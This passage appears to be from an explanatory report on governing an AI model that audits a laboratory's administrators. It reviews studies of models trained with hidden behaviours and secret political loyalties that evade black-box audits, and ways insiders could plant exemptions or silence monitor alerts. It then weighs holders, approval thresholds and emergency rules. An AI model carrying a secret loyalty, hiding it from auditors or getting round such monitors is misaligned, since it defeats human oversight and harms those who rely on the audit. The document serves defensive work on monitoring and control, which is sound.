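*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a more recent method that also uses the model's training data. In the paper's tests, the method detected all seven hidden behaviours, while the introspection adapters missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong behaviours instead. The new method also made about half as many false reports, but seven behaviours are a small sample. An evaluator should use these reports to choose which administrators to test next, not as evidence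 against them.

### A loyalty to one person

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested something closer to the engineer's plan. They trained three sizes of an open model (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one politician. They also trained the models to refuse in similar conversations where the user did not hold such views or a different politician would benefit. After training, the loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 1 percent of conversations about another politician.

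Auditors who could only send text to the models and read their replies tried five methods, including asking directly and forcing a model to begin its reply with certain words. No reply revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician the models favoured. Knowing what kind of user would trigger the loyalty didn't help. Once the auditors knew the politician, the best method revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 replies (17 percent) from one model.

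This result is less discouraging for the laboratory because the difficult part was knowing whom to ask about, and the laboratory has a list of 40 names. If a model admits its loyalty in 5 of 30 replies, and untouched models never do, an auditor who asks 30 times will probably find it. But when a smaller share of the training data was poisoned, at most one reply in 30 revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew which politician to ask about. A careful insider could also train the model not to confess.

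Lamerton and Roger found it more useful to inspect the training data. They had another language model rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125 percent of the data was poisoned, this fell to 1 of 3. They argue that one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable, though these counts are very small.

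Poisoned examples for an auditing model would also be harder to recognise than a conversation that encourages violence, because a record wrongly labelled "clear" looks like thousands of others. The evaluator should check those labels against tickets and alarms, especially for sessions that accessed the weights. These checks have limits, since innocuous-looking data passed traits to a model in experiments cited by the research agenda. The laboratory should also publish a fingerprint of the training data before training begins, so that the evaluator can confirm she is reading the data it really used.

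### Comparing independently built models

Software engineers have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code that inserted the password and the code that copied both into later versions. Thompson could then delete this code from the compiler's source, and anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong. The loyal models Forethought describes would pass their loyalty to later generations in much the same way.

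David A. Wheeler replied with a method called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from an independent source. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the process is repeatable, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The second compiler can have flaws, but it must not contain the same trick.

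An outsider could check an auditing model by repeating its training from the published data, code and random seeds, then comparing the fingerprints of the two sets of weights. This would be expensive for a large model but might be practical if the laboratory had only adjusted an existing one. The training software must give exactly repeatable results. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights after training, but the check would miss a hidden exemption that an engineer had created by adding examples to the published data.

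The laboratory can instead have a second model from another developer judge the same records. Two different models won't produce identical verdicts even when neither has a hidden exemption, so the evaluator needs a statistical comparison instead of Wheeler's exact one. The evaluator measures how much more often the second model flags each administrator's sessions than the first model does, and looks for an administrator whose difference is much larger than his colleagues'.

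The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured this across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

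The figure comes from exam-style questions, so it doesn't measure how often two models would miss the same theft. Suppose each catches 80 percent of thefts. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4 percent. If the second model missed half of the thefts that the first missed, both would miss 10 percent. The second model would still be worth having, but it would add less than if the misses were independent.

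Shared errors do less harm when the goal is to find a planted exemption. If both models raise the same false alerts and miss the same subtle thefts, they disagree less often about honest administrators, so a pattern of disagreement about one person stands out more. The second model only has to lack the exemption and be good enough to catch the kind of theft it covers. If the exemption covers only a single theft, there is no earlier pattern to find, so analysts would have to investigate alerts from either model, which could nearly double their false alerts.

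Two models with different brand names are not necessarily independent. Both may have learned from the same public text or from another model's output, and the laboratory may have trained both on the same labelled records. If the engineer's examples are among those records, both models may learn to clear him. The same can happen if one person writes the instructions and exemptions for both. The research agenda suggests that defenders may need monitoring from an independent source. For the laboratory, the labelled records and the settings must be independent as well as the model.

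## Who should hold control of the auditing model

Once someone has approved an exemption, it passes every fingerprint check, so it matters who approves the model and its settings. The laboratory could leave approval to its security team, or give it to an internal audit unit that reports to the board, an outside auditor, a government body, or several of these jointly.

In the table, each holder approves the settings and also receives the alerts.

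| Holder | What it can see and change | Who can dismiss it | Who could silence an alert | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | All records and settings | The chief executive | The head of security, or one administrator with access to the settings | Staff approve the rules for auditing themselves |
| Internal audit unit | Everything inside the company, if the board insists | The board | The head of the unit, perhaps under pressure from directors | Another privileged account |
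| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The company, by hiring someone else | The lead auditor, or a company that withholds records | Leaked secrets, and an auditor who needs the fee |
| Government body | Whatever the law allows | Ministers or legislators | The head of the body, or the politicians who control it | Political misuse, and a new target for foreign spies |
| Five joint holders | Each sees its own part, and three must approve a change | Nobody alone, if replacing a holder also takes three approvals | Everyone who receives a copy, acting together | Deadlock, and more people with access |

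### The security team and the executives above it

The security team should keep answering urgent alerts because it knows the systems and can respond at three in the morning. An outsider who had to arrange access first might leave the backup account with its permission for hours. But some of the 40 administrators probably belong to the security team, so if it also controlled the auditing model, it would be approving the rules for checking its own members.

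Forethought argues that security must withstand even the most senior insiders, because executives may have, or demand, the permissions needed to plant a secret loyalty in a model. It recommends dividing development among teams and having several people review all the code, and suggests requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards. Forethought proposed these measures to prevent coups and did not discuss who should set the thresholds of an AI that audits staff, but the same standard readily applies. If one executive can order a change to the auditing model's settings, the safeguard fails, and a security team that reports to that executive can't prevent this, however honest its analysts are.

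Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but expects those that take few resources and are well justified to be harder to remove. It also notes that one side can't change a contract alone. The laboratory could therefore write its approval rule into its contracts with large customers, so that an executive would need their agreement to drop the rule.

### An internal audit unit

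Banks and listed companies commonly have an internal audit function, which checks their controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI developer could set one up. Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and staff they need. In the laboratory, the head of internal audit could read the exemption list at any time and take a complaint about the head of security straight to the directors.

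The unit's audits could cover logging, access controls and the protection of model weights. Auditors would test whether the logs capture the relevant events, monitoring produces usable alerts, and the response team can contain an incident under real conditions. Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, to show why reading policies isn't enough. Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not patched.

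They compare three ways to staff the unit:

| Staffing | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Employees only | Outsiders may see it as "marking one's own homework" | Low, because the auditors work inside the company's existing security |
| An internal head with outside specialists | Strong, if the roles are clear | Medium, though the head can keep the most sensitive files to himself |
| An outside firm | Looks strong, but the firm may also want to sell the company other services | High, or else the firm sees too little to be useful |

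Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head who can bring in specialists. As an example, they cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence. This method protects secrets, but it would be a poor way to check an exemption list because a dishonest controller could give a false answer.

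An internal audit unit also loses some of its independence if it approves the settings. Gomez and colleagues warn against letting auditors review controls they recently helped design. If the unit approved an exemption in March and audited it in June, it would be reviewing its own decision. One solution is for the security team to propose changes, the unit to approve or refuse them, and somebody else to review the unit's decisions.

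Audits can also be too slow. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks, but the laboratory's administrator needed only ten minutes. Gomez and colleagues suggest continuous automated auditing for fast-changing systems, but acknowledge that it may create an "infinite regress" because the audit tools need oversight too. They come no closer to addressing who should control an AI auditor, and their proposal mostly concerns the organisation around it.

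### An outside auditor

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit alone insufficiently independent. They propose that outside auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and its information security. They also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, since audits differ greatly in depth.

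| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can miss | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spends a few weeks or months testing one system, and largely takes the company's word for the rest | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on several systems, internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Long-running concealment, and problems outside the samples | Early to mid-2026 |
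| AAL-3, high | Stays for years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception through compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, using several independently chosen teams, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods and flaws that nobody yet knows about | Possibly late 2027 |

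The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company that spends billions on computing could afford any of these audits, so the shortage of qualified auditors and workable methods is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

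For control of an auditing model, the important step is from AAL-3 to AAL-4. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor can inspect any system and might well notice a crude exemption, but still assumes that the monitoring works as intended, which is false if someone has tampered with the auditing model. Only AAL-4 auditors test the verification machinery itself against people who are trying to cheat.

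An outside auditor could have strong influence without the power to change the settings. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and to lapse or go under review when one of them changes materially. They say that changes to details such as monitoring thresholds can make an old audit misleading. If an auditor certifies the laboratory with version 12 of its settings and the laboratory then adds an exemption, it can keep operating, but customers will see that the certificate is under review. The auditor needs only the fingerprints and a right to ask what changed, not an administrator's account. Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a material change, which is the weak point of this approach.

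The auditor also needs to be able to afford to lose the client. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still fear losing future work. In other industries, it is a common warning sign when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's revenue. Few companies build frontier AI, so a specialist auditor could find it hard to stay below that share. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company, which would exclude many of the people who know the most about it.

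Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could inspect audits and revoke auditors' credentials. They model it on the board that Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to oversee the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients, but it would also be another organisation that needs access to sensitive reports.

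### A government body

The main reason to give a government body control is that a company can't dismiss a regulator. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as the US aviation authority inspects aircraft. He also wants outside experts to test models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. These tests concern what a model can do, so the agency could keep a dangerous model off the market without ever examining how the company monitors its own administrators.

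An agency that directly controlled an auditing model would gain sensitive information about a company's staff and research. Officials could use the model to look for the company's contacts with journalists or political opponents, and a spy inside the agency could learn which employees have access to the weights. The government may also want the model to favour the officials in power, a conflict of interest that the Foundation for American Innovation has described.

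Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all intellectual work. She recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts binding legal authority over the main decisions. She also wants an internal audit function in addition to ordinary government oversight, and a team that estimates risks separately from the people who manage them. These powers evidently still need to be separate under government ownership, since officials can also face pressure to finish quickly.

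One of her precedents is useful for routing alerts. In 1959, the US government set up a channel called CRITIC to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979, an automated system delivered each message to all its recipients at the same time, so no recipient could keep it from the others. Any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it. If the laboratory copied this design, it would need to watch whoever sent the alerts, because that person could stop one before anyone received it.

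To guard against capture, Forethought proposes giving logs to several trusted groups, including employees, the company's board, independent auditors, and legislators from all the major parties. The logs cover how people use powerful AI rather than administrators' access, so the proposal only indirectly concerns an auditing model. The same reasoning applies, though, because it is harder to hide something from all these groups than from one. But every full copy could leak, so the laboratory should give most recipients only fingerprints and numbered lists of alerts, with a right to demand details.

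### Approval by three of five holders

The laboratory can require any k of n holders to approve each change, rather than look for one trustworthy holder. It might choose the head of security, the head of internal audit, a non-executive director, an outside auditor and an embedded evaluator, and require three approvals. Each holder keeps a private signing key. The attested program that runs the auditing model loads a settings file only if at least three holders have signed the file's fingerprint.

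If each holder has an independent chance p of being corrupt, the chance that at least k of them are corrupt is:

the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from n. With five holders, three required approvals and a 5 percent chance that each holder is corrupt, the terms for three, four and five corrupt holders are about 0.1128, 0.0030 and 0.00003 percent. They add up to about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single holder.

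A higher threshold also makes it easier to block a legitimate change. The last column below shows how often too few holders would answer if each had an independent 30 percent chance of being unreachable at night.

| Approvals needed from five holders | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Refusals that block a change | Chance that too few answer at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.2% |
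| 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 83% |

The 0.12 percent figure that makes three approvals look like a sensible compromise holds only if the five holders are independent. If one executive can direct at least three of them, a thief needs only that executive, and the chance of corruption returns to 5 percent. Even if the executive controls only two, such as the head of security and the head of internal audit, the chance that three approvals can be bought rises to about 0.7 percent, six times as high.

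The power to appoint holders matters for the same reason. An executive who can replace holders one at a time could eventually choose three of the five himself, without corrupting anyone. Replacing a holder should therefore also require three approvals, and at least one approval for any exemption should come from someone the company does not employ.

The holders also need independent information. Forethought warns that audits run by a single, far more advanced AI project would be unreliable, partly because the AI doing the audit might itself be secretly loyal. A secretly loyal AI could mislead all five holders if they approved changes based on its summaries.

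Carelessness can do as much damage as corruption. If each of five holders independently has a 30 percent chance of signing a misleading request without reading it, three or more will sign it about 16 percent of the time. A request should therefore show the exact change, such as "exempt the backup account from alerts about permissions on the weights", and name the person who made it.

Receiving alerts needs a different rule from changing settings. Each alert should go to at least two independent people, any of whom can start an investigation. If three holders had to agree before an alert went out, three corrupt holders could silence it. With two recipients, each with the same 5 percent chance of being corrupt, both would be corrupt only 0.25 percent of the time. The second recipient could be an outside auditor who at first sees only the number and time of each alert, then asks for the full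 file if a case closes without a convincing reason.

### Emergencies and refusals

Three refusals can block a useful change as well as a dishonest one. An outside auditor might refuse everything to avoid blame, and two managers might object to a stricter threshold because it would create work for their staff. The laboratory can limit the harm by making every exemption expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless three holders renew it. If the holders can't agree, the exemption lapses and the model audits more activity, which is less convenient but safer than auditing less.

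Some changes can't wait for three signatures. Suppose a faulty software update makes the auditing model flag all 8,000 actions in a day, and the real alerts disappear among the false ones. One holder on call should be able to approve a temporary change, on these terms:

- The program accepts a single signature only for a change that expires within 12 hours, measured by a clock the administrators don't control.
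- All five holders receive the new settings immediately.
- The system keeps storing every access record, and alerts about the model weights continue.
- When the change expires, the old settings return, and the model judges the stored records again under them.
- Two holders who did not sign the change review it on the next working day.

This is break-glass access to the auditor itself, with the usual weakness that a dishonest holder can wait for a real emergency. The temporary change must not cover the weights, because a theft during the 12 hours might not raise an alert until the thief already has the file. The automatic expiry is more important than the review, because it restores the old settings even if everyone forgets the review, so the exemption can't become permanent. If the same holder approves an emergency change every week, the others should find out why.

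### Embedded evaluators and audit duties

AI companies have promised outsiders more access, but it is not yet clear that this includes any control. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and says they will get deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. It has set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on how governments can support this, covering who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

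The commitment lets evaluators see more of what the company does, but Anthropic has not said that they may approve, refuse or change the settings of its internal monitoring. Altman reportedly pledged only to match it. If the company let an embedded evaluator read the exemption list and each change to it, she could still do most of what the laboratory's outside evaluator does, except block a bad version before it takes effect.

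This will soon matter because Anthropic aims to have AI reviewing records of its human and AI insiders by 1 January 2027, 17 days after the deadline for the proposal. Its published description of that goal does not specify who will approve the reviewing AI's settings. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its safety roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. Many people could therefore notice if the company quietly weakened a goal, but they would not necessarily notice if somebody changed a threshold.

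Legal duties are also growing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, requires audits from 2028. A duty to undergo an audit is different from a duty to share control. An auditor can find a bad exemption and report it, but unless the law also restricts later changes, the company could add another the next day.

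### When alerts go to the customer

Anthropic has built a system that sends alerts to someone other than the model's supplier, though it monitors how people use Claude rather than what administrators do. The company began keeping customers' data for 30 days with its Claude Fable 5 model, because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Many banks and other regulated firms found this retention difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the solution, which the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026.

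Customers can store the activity data in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Each of these options is voluntary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find people to handle the alerts.

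According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing a system that would send a narrow safety signal to OpenAI itself without revealing the customer's prompts or the model's answers. This would make it harder for a corrupt employee at the customer to hide a problem from OpenAI, but the customer would have to trust OpenAI's claim that the signal reveals so little.

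Anthropic's arrangement divides control between Anthropic and the customer without requiring them to act together. Anthropic operates the detection, so someone there could weaken it, and the customer receives the flags, so someone there could ignore them. If each organisation had an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one was corrupt and could silence an alert would be almost 10 percent. Anthropic does not say who sets the detection thresholds or whether customers can see when they change. The division is still reasonable for a bank whose main concern is who reads its confidential data.

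This arrangement would suit the laboratory less well, because the administrators who run its cloud account might control the stored records, the encryption keys and the alert queue. If the laboratory bought its auditing model on similar terms, it should ask the supplier to send the outside auditor a daily count of flags, without their contents, so that the auditor could compare it with the number of cases the laboratory had opened.
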